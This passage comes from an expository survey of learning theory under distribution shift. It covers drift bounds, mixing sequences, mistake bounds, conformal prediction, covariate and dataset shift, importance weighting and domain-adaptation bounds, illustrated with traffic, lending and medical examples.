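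Halving the permitted error ε therefore cuts the tolerable drift to less than a quarter. A better algorithm would not help much, since Helmbold and Long proved that for half-spaces and axis-aligned boxes in n dimensions, no algorithm, whatever its computing power, can tolerate a drift greater than a constant times ε²/n.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, let inputs and labels drift together. For a window of m examples and a drift rate of Δ, their bound on how much worse the learner does than the best hypothesis in the class is √(d/m) + (m + 1)Δ, with the constants set to 1. If d is 1 and Δ is one in a million, a window of 100 examples gives a bound of 10 percentage points, and a window of 6,300 gives 1.9. A window of 100,000 gives 10.3, because most of its examples are out of date. With the best window, the bound grows as the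 cube root of dΔ, so halving the bound requires drift eight times slower. Barve and Long had earlier proved, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, that in general no algorithm can improve on this rate.

At the traffic lights, the share of bicycles rose from 2 to 20 percent. If the share had grown by one part in a million with each case, the rise would have taken 180,000 cases, and a learner with a window of 6,300 could have kept up. If the lane opens overnight, the premise of gradual drift is false at that step, and the bound gives no useful guarantee until new labelled cases have filled the window.

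Choosing the window also requires a value for Δ. Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out that the distance used in earlier work to measure drift cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples. They replaced it with one that counts only changes affecting the error of some hypothesis in the class, and which can in some settings be estimated from unlabelled data. But the bound requires a limit on future drift, which even a good estimate of past drift does not provide.

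### Dependence that fades

Another line of work keeps the distribution fixed but does not assume independence. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, extended the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to sequences that are stationary and mixing. Stationary means that the probability of any pattern does not depend on when it starts, and mixing means that events become almost independent as the time between them grows.

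The coefficient β(m) is the usual measure of how strongly the future depends on the past. An event that combines the past with what happens after a gap of m steps has an actual probability and a probability it would have if past and future were independent. β(m) is the largest difference between the two over all such events, and the sequence is β-mixing if β(m) tends to zero as m grows.

Yu's method cuts the sequence into blocks and discards every second one. The gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent, so the classical theorems apply to them with a penalty that depends on β. Each remaining block then counts as roughly one example, however many observations it contains.

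McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, calculated how much blocking reduces the effective sample size on real data. They used 12,150 daily changes in the interest rate on ten-year US Treasury bonds, from January 1962 to August 2010. With blocks and gaps of seven days each, the effective sample size was 867. For a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability, their theorem also requires 4 × 866 × β(7) to be less than 0.05, so the mixing coefficient β(7) must be below about 14 in a million.

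Nobody knew the true β for interest rates, so McDonald and colleagues calculated it from a fitted model, under what they call generous assumptions. Their bound on the expected squared error of their forecasts was 0.0079. A forecast of no change every day would have exceeded that error on three days in 48 years, so the bound, though valid under its premises, was very loose.

For some processes the coefficients are easier to find. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives explicit effective sample sizes for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. In a chain with two states, dependence shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Suppose that each minute a queue forms at an empty junction with probability 5 percent, and an existing queue clears with probability 15 percent. The factor is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.8.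 About 11 percent of the dependence is left after ten minutes, and about 14 millionths after 50 minutes.

Blocking often gives bounds that are too loose. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, note that dividing the sample size by the block length k is right only in the worst case, when every observation is repeated k times. For squared error and a wide range of hypothesis classes, they proved that with enough data the main term of the bound does not depend directly on the mixing rate. Slow mixing affects only terms that shrink quickly as the sample grows. But like Yu, they require a stationary sequence, so their result does not cover changes in the distribution, such as when a cycle lane opens.

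### Cases chosen by an opponent

Learning can be analysed without a distribution by counting mistakes. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label and is then told the correct answer. A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions over any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an opponent who knows exactly how the learner works.

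The simplest method with such a bound is the halving algorithm. It starts with all N hypotheses in a class, one of which is always right.

1. For each input, it predicts whatever the majority of the remaining hypotheses predict.
2. When the answer arrives, it discards every hypothesis that was wrong.
3. If the prediction was a mistake, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong, so at most half survive. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M are left.
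4. The correct hypothesis always survives, so N/2^M is at least 1, and M is at most log₂ N.

For conjunctions over 20 variables, N is 3^20 and log₂ N is 31.7, so the algorithm makes at most 31 mistakes, however long the sequence is. This bound has no ε or δ because it involves no randomness.

Polling 3.5 billion hypotheses for every animal would be slow, but for conjunctions the deletion method that Kearns and colleagues describe is quicker. It starts by requiring all 40 conditions (each variable and its negation), so it rejects every animal up to and including the first lion. It then deletes the 20 conditions that the lion fails. It never accepts an animal that is not a lion, and after each later mistake it deletes at least one more condition, so it makes at most 21 mistakes.

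Some classes that are easy under the i.i.d. assumption become impossible here. For the rules "at most a", 1,284 random examples were enough. An opponent can begin with the number 0.5 and declare whatever the learner predicts to be wrong. If the answer is that 0.5 is above a, the opponent asks about 0.25 next, and otherwise about 0.75. Some value of a always remains consistent with every answer so far, so the learner can be wrong every time, for ever. The largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force in this way is called the Littlestone dimension of the class. It is infinite for these rules, although their VC dimension is 1. (On a computer that stores a in 64 bits, the class is finite and the halving algorithm would stop making mistakes after 64.)

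The halving algorithm fails if no hypothesis is perfect, since it may discard them all. *Lecture 15*, a set of course notes (Krishnamurthy, 2017), introduces regret to relax this requirement. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single hypothesis in the class, chosen with hindsight. A standard algorithm gives every hypothesis a weight, lowers it after each mistake, and predicts with a hypothesis drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Its expected regret after T predictions is at most 2√(T·ln N). For the conjunctions, this bound is about 937 extra mistakes in 10,000 predictions, or 9.4 percent, and falls to about 0.9 percent after a million.

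These guarantees need no assumption about where the inputs come from, but they require the learner to receive the correct answer after every prediction. A spam filter gets some answers from users who move messages between folders, but a detector at a road junction that misses a cyclist may never receive any.

The class also has to contain a good rule. After the cycle lane opens, the best rule based on the metal detector is still "high means somebody", which is wrong 20 percent of the time. A learner that used this rule from the start would have zero regret even though it would miss every bicycle.

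A mistake bound also doesn't limit how much harm a single mistake does, so a guarantee of at most 31 false alarms would have done little to reassure the officers at NORAD. It doesn't limit when the mistakes happen either. All 31 may come in the first 31 cases, or the last may come after ten years without a mistake.

### Exchangeability and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis relied on the same property when they shuffled their two samples. Slips drawn from a box without being put back are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left in the box.

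The method outputs a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Suppose engineers have a rule that forecasts how long a driver will wait at the junction. They take 99 examples that the rule was not trained on and rank the forecast errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 12 seconds, they report each new forecast as plus or minus 12 seconds. When the 99 examples and the new case are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true wait.

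This argument holds even if the rule is bad, since a bad rule only makes the ranges wider. It doesn't depend on VC dimension or the shape of the distribution. However, the 90 percent is an average over all cases. If one driver in 50 arrives behind a broken-down lorry, the range could be wrong for all of those drivers and the guarantee would still hold.

Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of the method, explains in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) that the i.i.d. assumption and exchangeability are in effect equivalent for infinite sequences. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every case independently from it. The difference matters for finite sequences, and Vovk recalls Andrei Kolmogorov remarking that these are all anyone can see. Even so, the stronger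 i.i.d. assumption gains little for this kind of prediction. Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman proved that any method of producing such sets that is valid for i.i.d. data can be converted into a conformal one with only a limited loss of precision.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the data depart from exchangeability. In 2023, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a bound on how far coverage (the probability that the set contains the true answer) can fall below its target. The bound is a weighted sum with one term for each old example, which measures how much the distribution of the data would change if that example and the new case traded places. The user fixes the weights in advance and can give recent examples more weight. For stationary mixing data, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) and *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) use Yu's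 blocks to bound the shortfall in terms of β.

In 2003, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman also introduced a way to test exchangeability while the data arrive. The test scores each new case for how strange it looks and ranks that score among all the scores so far. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the ranks will not be equally likely, at odds that are fair if they are. For example, the gambler's capital might grow by 50% whenever a case ranks in the stranger half, and shrink by 50% otherwise.

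Under exchangeability, the next bet leaves the gambler's capital unchanged on average. A process with this property is called a martingale, and the probability that a non-negative martingale ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 percent. Reaching that level is therefore strong evidence against exchangeability, and checking the balance after every case does not weaken that evidence. Suppose that after the cycle lane opens, 80 percent of cases rank in the stranger half. A gambler with one unit at that point would typically reach 100 units after about 25 cases.

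A deployed system could use this as an alarm that its assumption has failed. The alarm can sound only after the change has begun, and only if the change affects the score. If the score uses only the metal detector's reading, and the share of low readings stays the same while bicycles replace empty road, the gambler will win nothing. The gambler's failure to win is therefore weak evidence that the assumption still holds.

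Vovk repeats Leibniz's objection to Jacob Bernoulli, who had assumed i.i.d. trials in proving the first law of large numbers. Leibniz replied that the world is in constant flux, so causes and probabilities do not stay constant. Vovk has no doubt that the assumption is very limited, but he is unsure whether researchers should first find out all that it allows and then relax it, or begin somewhere else. He is impressed by the algorithms that came from the first approach, but writes that "even now I am uncertain about it".

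### Which processes permit learning at all

Vovk's paper also quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who complained that nearly all of statistics and machine learning assumes "a bag of exchangeable goodies". Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, asked what can still be learned if the data may come from any random process, not necessarily independent or stationary. At each step, the process has some distribution for the next case given everything so far. They score a hypothesis by its average error under these distributions, and call a class of hypotheses learnable if some learner's excess error over the best hypothesis in the class tends to zero for every process.

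They proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is learnable against an opponent, that is, when its Littlestone dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, no learner can guarantee an average excess below 12.5 percentage points, however many examples it sees. The rules "at most a" are therefore not learnable here either. A guarantee for every possible process is as hard to achieve as one against an opponent, presumably because some of those processes behave like an opponent.

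A finite dimension is enough even when mixing fails. In one of their examples, which concerns numerical predictions, a random amount drawn once at the start shifts every output. The first and last outputs remain related however far apart they are, yet a learner that simply fits the data learns the shift and does as well as possible. But the learner is scored on the same stretch of the process that supplied its examples. That stretch is representative of the future under the i.i.d. assumption, but may not be for a general process.

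In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) allowed every possible target rule and asked which processes still permit learning, rather than fixing a class of hypotheses and allowing every process. Learning here means that the long-run average loss on future cases tends to zero as the training sample grows. Hanneke regards i.i.d. and stationarity as assumptions of convenience. He wanted to assume only that learning is possible, since anyone who attempts to learn has already assumed this.

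His answer is a condition on how often the process visits small regions. For any sequence of regions, each inside the last, that shrinks until no point belongs to all of them, the expected long-run share of cases in these regions must shrink to zero. An i.i.d. process satisfies this because the share equals the region's probability, which also shrinks to zero. A process whose cases are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on does not. The regions "every number above k" shrink to nothing as k grows, yet the long-run share of cases in each one is 100%. If the right answer can depend on the number in any way, old cases provide no information about new ones.

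The condition is the same for a learner that stops learning after training and for one that keeps adjusting to new inputs without seeing their labels. But Hanneke found a single adjusting algorithm that succeeds under every process satisfying the condition, and proved that no algorithm that stops learning after training can do so. If the learner also receives the labels of new inputs, learning is possible under some additional processes.

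This premise is much weaker than i.i.d. and allows the distribution of inputs to change. It still requires that the right answer for a given input never change, which rules out a message that used to be acceptable and now counts as spam. The result also holds only in the limit and has no rate of convergence, so it gives no guarantee to engineers who trained on a fixed number of cases before the lane opened.

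Hanneke argues that no statistical test of the data, however long it runs, can reliably distinguish the processes that permit learning from those that do not, so the possibility of learning has to remain an assumption.

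## Naming the ways data can change: covariate shift and dataset shift (2000 to 2009)

A bank's scoring rule predicts from a loan application whether the customer will repay. The customers change with the economy, competitors' prices and the bank's own advertising, so lenders had to deal with changing data. Classification research usually assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. The statistician David Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspected that this assumption is more often false than true.

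Hand thought that changes in the data made much of the field's recent progress doubtful. He took ten data sets and compared the best published method for each with linear discriminant analysis, a technique from 1936 that separates classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Measured against always guessing the most common class, the old technique achieved about 85 percent or more of the best method's improvement. Newer methods gained their advantage from finer details of the training distribution, and Hand expected those details to change first.

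### Loans that take two years to judge

Hand had records of 92,258 customers who took out unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. Each loan ran for 24 months, and 8.86 percent of the customers were bad risks. Using every second customer among the first 5,000, he fitted a linear discriminant analysis and a classification tree, which sorts applicants by a branching series of questions and can follow more complicated patterns. He then tested both on the customers he had left out, up to the 60,000th. The tree made less costly mistakes at first, but its advantage was visibly shrinking at around the 40,000th customer.

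The bank could not have used the tree for most of that period, because it takes 24 months to know that a customer has repaid a 24-month loan. Defaults come to light sooner, but a sample that included only the early outcomes would be biased. The bank was making about 1,560 of these loans a month, so some 37,500 more customers would have borrowed before it knew how the first 5,000 loans had turned out. The tree would have begun to lose its advantage at about the time the bank could first use it.

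A held-out test set from the same months as the training examples would not have revealed the change, because it would have had the same distribution as they did. Keeping only recent examples, as Helmbold and Long's learner does, would not have been enough either, because the newest complete example would always have been two years old.

Lenders have another difficulty even when nothing changes over time. A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay, but never learns what the rejected ones would have done. It trains its next rule on the accepted applicants but must use it on everyone who applies. The industry calls attempts to account for the missing outcomes reject inference. Hand expected similar distortions in medicine, where social and economic circumstances affect which patients reach the hospital that supplies the training cases. The definitions of the labels can also change.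 Lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months of arrears, but might find four months more useful in a different economy.

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed about all these problems and added that representative data usually matter more than the choice of method. But he denied that older methods are any safer. The remedy is to fit the training data less closely, which statisticians call regularization. Most modern methods have a setting that controls it, whereas the older ones apply a fixed, arbitrary amount. Friedman advised using more regularization than the usual tests suggest, because those tests assume that the distribution stays constant. He also thought the problem was less common in science and engineering, where the laws behind the data are more stable than consumers' habits.

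Stine (2006), in another *Comment*, described a model he had helped a company build to identify promising job applicants. It took two years to see which recruits succeeded, and by then the economy had changed, different people were applying, and the company had rearranged its application form to emphasize the questions that the model used. The model was a disappointment. Stine nevertheless wanted more real examples from Hand, since anyone can construct artificial ones to support either side.

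Hand conceded Friedman's point about regularization, but wrote in *Rejoinder* (2006) that someone who cannot tell how much regularization a problem needs has no reason to expect a heavily regularized modern method to do better than an old one. He added that statisticians already had tools for drift and biased selection but seldom built them into classification rules. Friedman seems right that simplicity gives no special protection. But regularization is a blunt remedy, because it makes a rule rely less on all the training data without using any knowledge of what has changed.

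### Covariate shift and importance weighting

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira had already published one way to use such knowledge in his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Statisticians call the inputs of a prediction covariates. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels for any given input stays the same. Shimodaira's examples were sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the inputs researchers observe can have a different distribution from those in the whole population.

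The correction uses the importance weights introduced earlier, w(z) = Q(z)/P(z), where P is a case's probability in training and Q its probability in deployment. Let L(z) be the loss, which is 1 if the hypothesis is wrong on z and 0 if it is right. Then:

deployment error = Σ Q(z)·L(z) = Σ P(z)·w(z)·L(z)

The second sum is an average over the training distribution, so people with only training examples can estimate the deployment error by multiplying each mistake by the weight of its case and averaging the results. A learning algorithm can then choose the hypothesis with the lowest weighted average instead of the one with the fewest mistakes.

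This identity does not depend on the kind of shift. But a case includes its label, so in general people would need labelled cases from deployment to work out the weights, and if they had plenty of those they could simply train on them. Covariate shift removes the difficulty. Write x for the input and y for the label:

w(x, y) = Q(x)·Q(y given x) / (P(x)·P(y given x)) = Q(x)/P(x)

The two conditional probabilities cancel because they are equal under covariate shift, so the weight depends only on the input. A bank already has this year's applications, though it must wait two years for the outcomes.

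In the earlier example, where a rare region grows from 1 to 30 percent of cases, the weights are 30 inside the region and about 0.71 outside it. Among 10,000 training examples, about 100 come from the rare region and count as 3,000 after weighting, while the other 9,900 count as 7,000.

The rule from that example, A, is always wrong in the rare region and right elsewhere. Suppose another rule, B, is always right in the rare region and wrong on 5 percent of the other cases. Without weights, A looks better, with an error of 1 percent against B's 4.95 percent. With weights, A's error is 30 percent and B's is 3.5 percent, the same errors they will have in deployment.

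### What the weights cost

The weighted estimate is right on average but less reliable than an ordinary one, because everything it contains about 30 percent of deployment comes from 100 examples. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out the price for the case where the weights are known. For a single hypothesis and m examples, the main term in their bound on the deployment error in excess of the weighted estimate is

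√(2·E[w²]·ln(1/δ) / m),

where E[w²] is the average squared weight under the training distribution. In the example this is 0.01 × 30² + 0.99 × 0.71², or about 9.5. If the examples came straight from deployment, every weight would be 1 and so would E[w²]. By this measure, 10,000 weighted examples carry the information of 10,000/9.5, or about 1,050, examples from deployment.

Some estimates are less precise than this. Rule A makes all its mistakes in the rare region, and the number of examples from that region varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 10. Each of these examples adds 0.3 percentage points to the estimated error, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about 3 points. A test on 236 cases from deployment would be as precise.

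Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound that depends on E[w²] in a similar way, so a better proof could not remove this dependence. In some problems E[w²] is infinite. Suppose the training inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the deployment inputs follow one with the same centre but a standard deviation of 10. Very few training inputs are far from the centre, and those few get enormous weights. The most extreme of m examples has a weight of the order of m^0.99, so it can count for nearly as much as the whole sample.

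For two such curves, E[w²] is finite only if the training curve's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times that of the deployment curve. In a simulation with two-dimensional inputs, the learner found a good rule fairly quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but when it was 0.3, the error was still close to 50 percent after 5,000 examples.

The identity fails where training has no cases, because the weighted average covers only training cases and omits any deployment case that could not have occurred among them. If the rare region had contained no training cases but still made up 30 percent of deployment, rule A's weighted error would have been zero. Stine repeats an example from Hand in which a bank finds that drivers of white cars are poor risks and stops lending to them. When a successor refits the rule some years later, no customer drives a white car, so the risk no longer appears in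 the data. Reweighting cannot recover it, because the data contain no such customers to weight.

In practice people also have to estimate the weights. Estimating the two input distributions separately and dividing one by the other tends to work badly when there are many variables, so Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, fitted the ratio directly. They modelled it as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on deployment inputs. They chose the heights of the bumps to maximise the average logarithm of the modelled ratio over the deployment inputs, while keeping its average over the training inputs equal to 1.

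Another common method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). In the rare region, p is 30/31, so the weight is 30.

### When people choose which cases to record

Economists studied unrepresentative samples long before machine learning researchers did. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) connect the two literatures in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* by asking what determines whether a case enters the training set.

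If selection is unrelated to the case, it causes no shift. If it depends only on the recorded inputs, it can cause covariate shift, and the right weight for each case is proportional to one divided by its probability of selection. For example, if a bank accepts 90 percent of applicants with high incomes and 30 percent of those with low incomes, each accepted applicant with a low income needs three times the weight of one with a high income. The bank can estimate these probabilities because it keeps the applications it rejects. But if it rejects everyone below a fixed score, their probability of selection is zero and the method fails.

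Selection may also depend on something that affects the outcome and that nobody recorded. Suppose loan officers go partly by their impression of an applicant. Someone who looks weak on paper but gets a loan anyway probably made a good impression, and may be more likely to repay than the paper record suggests. The accepted applicants with weak records would then give a misleading picture of the rejected ones. James Heckman, an economist, published the best-known correction in 1979:

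1. Fit a model of who gets accepted. It gives each applicant a score v, and the probability of acceptance is Φ(v), the share of a standard normal distribution below v.
2. For each accepted applicant, calculate λ = φ(v)/Φ(v), where φ is the height of the normal curve. This is the average strength of the unrecorded factor, in standard deviations, among people accepted with that score. It is about 1.75 for someone who had a 10 percent chance of acceptance and about 0.19 for someone who had a 90 percent chance.
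3. Fit the model of the outcome with λ as an additional input.

Heckman proved that this removes the bias if both models are linear and the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution. The correction often also needs a variable that strongly affects acceptance but does not belong in the outcome model. Without one, λ may nearly duplicate the information already in that model and correct very little.

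### Storkey's classification

The 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama, Schwaighofer and Lawrence, gave the subject a general name. In one chapter, Amos Storkey defined dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in deployment. He classified shifts by how they arise and drew a causal diagram for each kind, with arrows running from cause to effect.

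The joint probability of an input and its label always equals both P(x)·P(y given x) and P(y)·P(x given y). The diagrams matter because they show whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, and this determines which factor can change on its own. If the input causes the label, P(x) can change without affecting how inputs produce labels. If the label causes the input, P(y) can change without affecting how labels produce inputs.

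| Kind of shift | What may change | What stays fixed | Causal diagram | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The distribution of labels for a given input | Input → label | Importance weights, if the model needs them |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift | How common each label is | The distribution of inputs for a given label | Label → input | Adjust predictions to the new label frequencies |
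| Sample selection bias | Which cases enter the training set | The population and the way selection works | Input, label or both → selection | Model the selection |
| Imbalanced data | The share of each label, which designers alter on purpose | The distribution of inputs for a given label | Label → input, and label → selection | Undo the known alteration |
| Domain shift | How the measurement turns an underlying quantity into an input | How that quantity relates to the label | Quantity → input, and quantity → label | Estimate the change in measurement and reverse it |
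| Source component shift | The share of cases from each source | Inputs and labels within each source | Source → input and label | Estimate the new shares and recombine the sources |

Imbalanced data is the easiest kind of shift to correct because the designers caused it themselves. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, they may train on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments so that the training set contains enough fraud. If the learned rule then gives a payment even odds of being fraudulent, the true odds are 1 to 999.

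Domain shift would occur if the city replaced the metal detector at the traffic lights with one that reads twice as high for the same vehicle. The relation between metal and traffic would stay the same. Engineers could drive a few known vehicles over both detectors to work out the conversion, then keep using the old rule.

The cycle lane is an example of source component shift, with empty road, cars and bicycles as the sources. It is not covariate shift, at least when the reading is the only input, because the share of low readings with somebody waiting rises from about 4 percent (2/52) to 33 percent (20/60). Nor is it prior probability shift, since the share of waiting people who produce a high reading falls from 96 to 67 percent. Engineers could estimate the new share of cars from the high readings, but not the new share of bicycles, because bicycles and empty road both give low readings.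 With a camera that could tell them apart, the same cycle lane would cause only covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on the variables people chose, as David Corfield argued in the same book.

### Two explanations of the same fever count

Each row of the table is an assumption about the world, and the deployment inputs alone may not show which row applies. Suppose a hospital trains a rule on patients of whom half have influenza. Fever occurs in 90 percent of those with influenza and 10 percent of the others, so half of all the patients have a fever, and 90 percent of the feverish patients have influenza. Some months later, only 14 percent of patients have a fever, and no new diagnoses have come in. (The figures are invented.)

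If this is prior probability shift, influenza has become rarer but still causes fever at the same rate. Its new share q satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14, so q is 5 percent. The probability that a feverish patient has influenza is now 0.9 × 0.05/0.14, or about 32 percent. If it is covariate shift, that probability is still 90 percent, and 21 percent of all patients have influenza. Both explanations are fully consistent with 14 percent of patients having a fever.

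Doctors would choose the first because they know from medicine that influenza causes fever and not the reverse. But that knowledge would mislead them if another infection that causes fever had arrived at the same time. The hospital could settle the question by testing some of the feverish patients.

Each kind of shift provides a different E in the verifiers' form "E implies S". Covariate shift, for example, lets the distribution of inputs change but requires the distribution of labels for a given input to stay the same. This premise requires less to stay constant than the i.i.d. assumption does, and because it specifies what must stay fixed, a doctor or a bank manager can dispute it. The standard corrections still keep much of the i.i.d. assumption. They treat the training cases as independent draws from one distribution and the deployment cases as independent draws from another, so they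 allow the distribution to change once but not continually.

### Conflicting names

Researchers did not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found dataset shift called concept drift, changing environments and fractures between data, among other names. One paper defined covariate shift as a change in the distribution of labels for a given input, though the usual definition holds that distribution fixed. Another gave two definitions of covariate shift that were not equivalent.

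They proposed to keep Storkey's meaning of "dataset shift". The term "covariate shift" would apply only to problems where the input causes the label, and "prior probability shift" only where the label causes the input. They used "concept shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and labels while the distribution of the cause stays the same, as when people's idea of spam changes. If both the relation and the distribution of the cause change, they considered the problem too hard to solve at present. The paper's concluding list mistakenly defines prior probability shift as keeping the distribution of labels for a given input fixed, although its formal definition correctly fixes the distribution of inputs for a given label.

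The direction of causation is also not always obvious. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat card fraud as a problem where the input causes the label, since the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally argue that the purchases look strange because a thief has the card, in which case the label causes the input and the correction would be different.

### Whether a good model needs weights

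Storkey objected that covariate shift alone is no reason to weight training examples. The rule predicts the label from the input, and under covariate shift the relation between the two is the same in training and deployment. If the model can represent that relation correctly and has learned it, it will be right for both common and rare inputs.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof for models that output probabilities and are scored with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For each input, the true label probabilities have the lowest expected loss, so they also have the lowest average loss however often each input occurs.

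Shimodaira had already proved both sides of this argument for large samples. Equal weights are best if the model is correct, because unequal ones waste information, but the best weight is Q(x)/P(x) if the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relation. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these two, and he derived a criterion for selecting them.

A simple case shows why misspecification matters. Suppose the correct answer is always x², but the model can only draw a straight line. If nearly all the training inputs are 0 or 1, the best line is close to y = x, which predicts 2 instead of 4 when x is 2. If the deployment inputs are mostly 1 and 2, weighting moves the line close to y = 3x − 2, which is right for both. A model with an x² term would learn the correct curve from either set of inputs, if all three values occur often enough.

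Hand had said much the same about the hospitals. Selection by recorded inputs would do no harm if those inputs included everything relevant and the model could take the true form, but he thought "it would be a brave person" who was confident of both. A model flexible enough to represent almost anything could take the true form, but Sugiyama and colleagues argued that a model that is too flexible fits the noise, so people have to choose how much flexibility to allow. They usually choose by comparing errors on held-out examples, and under covariate shift those comparisons are biased unless the errors are weighted.

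### Weights in large neural networks

Deep neural networks can fit their training examples perfectly. A network that makes no mistakes on them has zero weighted error, whatever the weights are. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what effect weighting has in that case. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with 5,000 training images of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256.

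The weights had a large effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the images, the share of new images that the networks classified as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78 percent of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. Each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which probably raised the first figure. The effect of weighting also faded as BERT, a language model, learned to recognize sentences with the same meaning.

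Byrd and Lipton drew a possible explanation from earlier theory about simpler, linear networks. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, further training moves its boundary towards the one with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their importance weights. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. But the size of the correction depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to how the data have changed.

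Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect of the weights fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that regularization only partly restores the effect, and that how much it restores depends on settings unrelated to the weights. Weights can still be useful for measuring error, because a network that fits its training examples perfectly still makes mistakes on held-out ones. The reply by Sugiyama and colleagues therefore still holds for choosing between models, but not for training a single network until it makes no mistakes on its training examples.

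More recent work has tried to reduce the information lost through weighting when inputs have many variables. The weights depend on every change in the inputs, including changes unrelated to the label. If the rare region in the earlier example differed from the rest only in an irrelevant detail, weighting would lose almost nine-tenths of the information in the sample without correcting anything.

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first train a network to condense each input into a few features that predict the label. They then estimate importance weights from those features and use them to fit the final rule. On six data sets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

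Their theory shows how much replacing the input variables with a few features could reduce the number of examples needed. The upper bound for ordinary weighting shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(2β + p)), where n is the number of examples, p is the number of input variables, and β is the smoothness of the functions involved. With d features, d replaces p. If β is 2 and p is 100, halving the bound takes 2^52 (more than four quadrillion) times as many examples. With five features, it takes about 23 times as many.

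This rate holds only if the features keep all the information in the input that is relevant to the label, in both training and deployment. Jiao and colleagues also prove a more general bound with a penalty for lost information. But the network learns its features from training labels alone, so it may discard a detail that mattered only in a region too rare to affect its training. Measuring how much that detail matters in deployment requires labelled cases from deployment.

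## What can be proved when training and deployment distributions differ (from 2006)

Engineers often have labelled training examples but only unlabelled cases from deployment. For example, a company that has trained a spam filter on its present users' mail can collect a new user's messages before that user has marked any of them. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Importance weighting is one approach, but it assumes covariate shift. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues instead assumed that some single rule would work well on both the training and deployment data.

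### A bound with three terms

The best-known version of their result is in a later article. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every hypothesis h in a class satisfies

deployment error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + D + λ

Any two hypotheses in the class disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of deployment inputs. D is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. (The article defines a divergence equal to 2D and halves it in the bound.) λ is the smallest sum, for any single hypothesis in the class, of its error under the training distribution and its error in deployment.

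The proof is short. Let h* be the hypothesis whose two errors add up to λ.

1. If h is wrong on a deployment case, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The deployment error of h is therefore at most the deployment error of h* plus the frequency with which h and h* disagree in deployment.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree in deployment at most D more often than in training.
3. When two hypotheses disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them is wrong. So the frequency of their disagreement in training is at most the training-distribution error of h plus that of h*.
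4. Adding these up gives the training-distribution error of h, D and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

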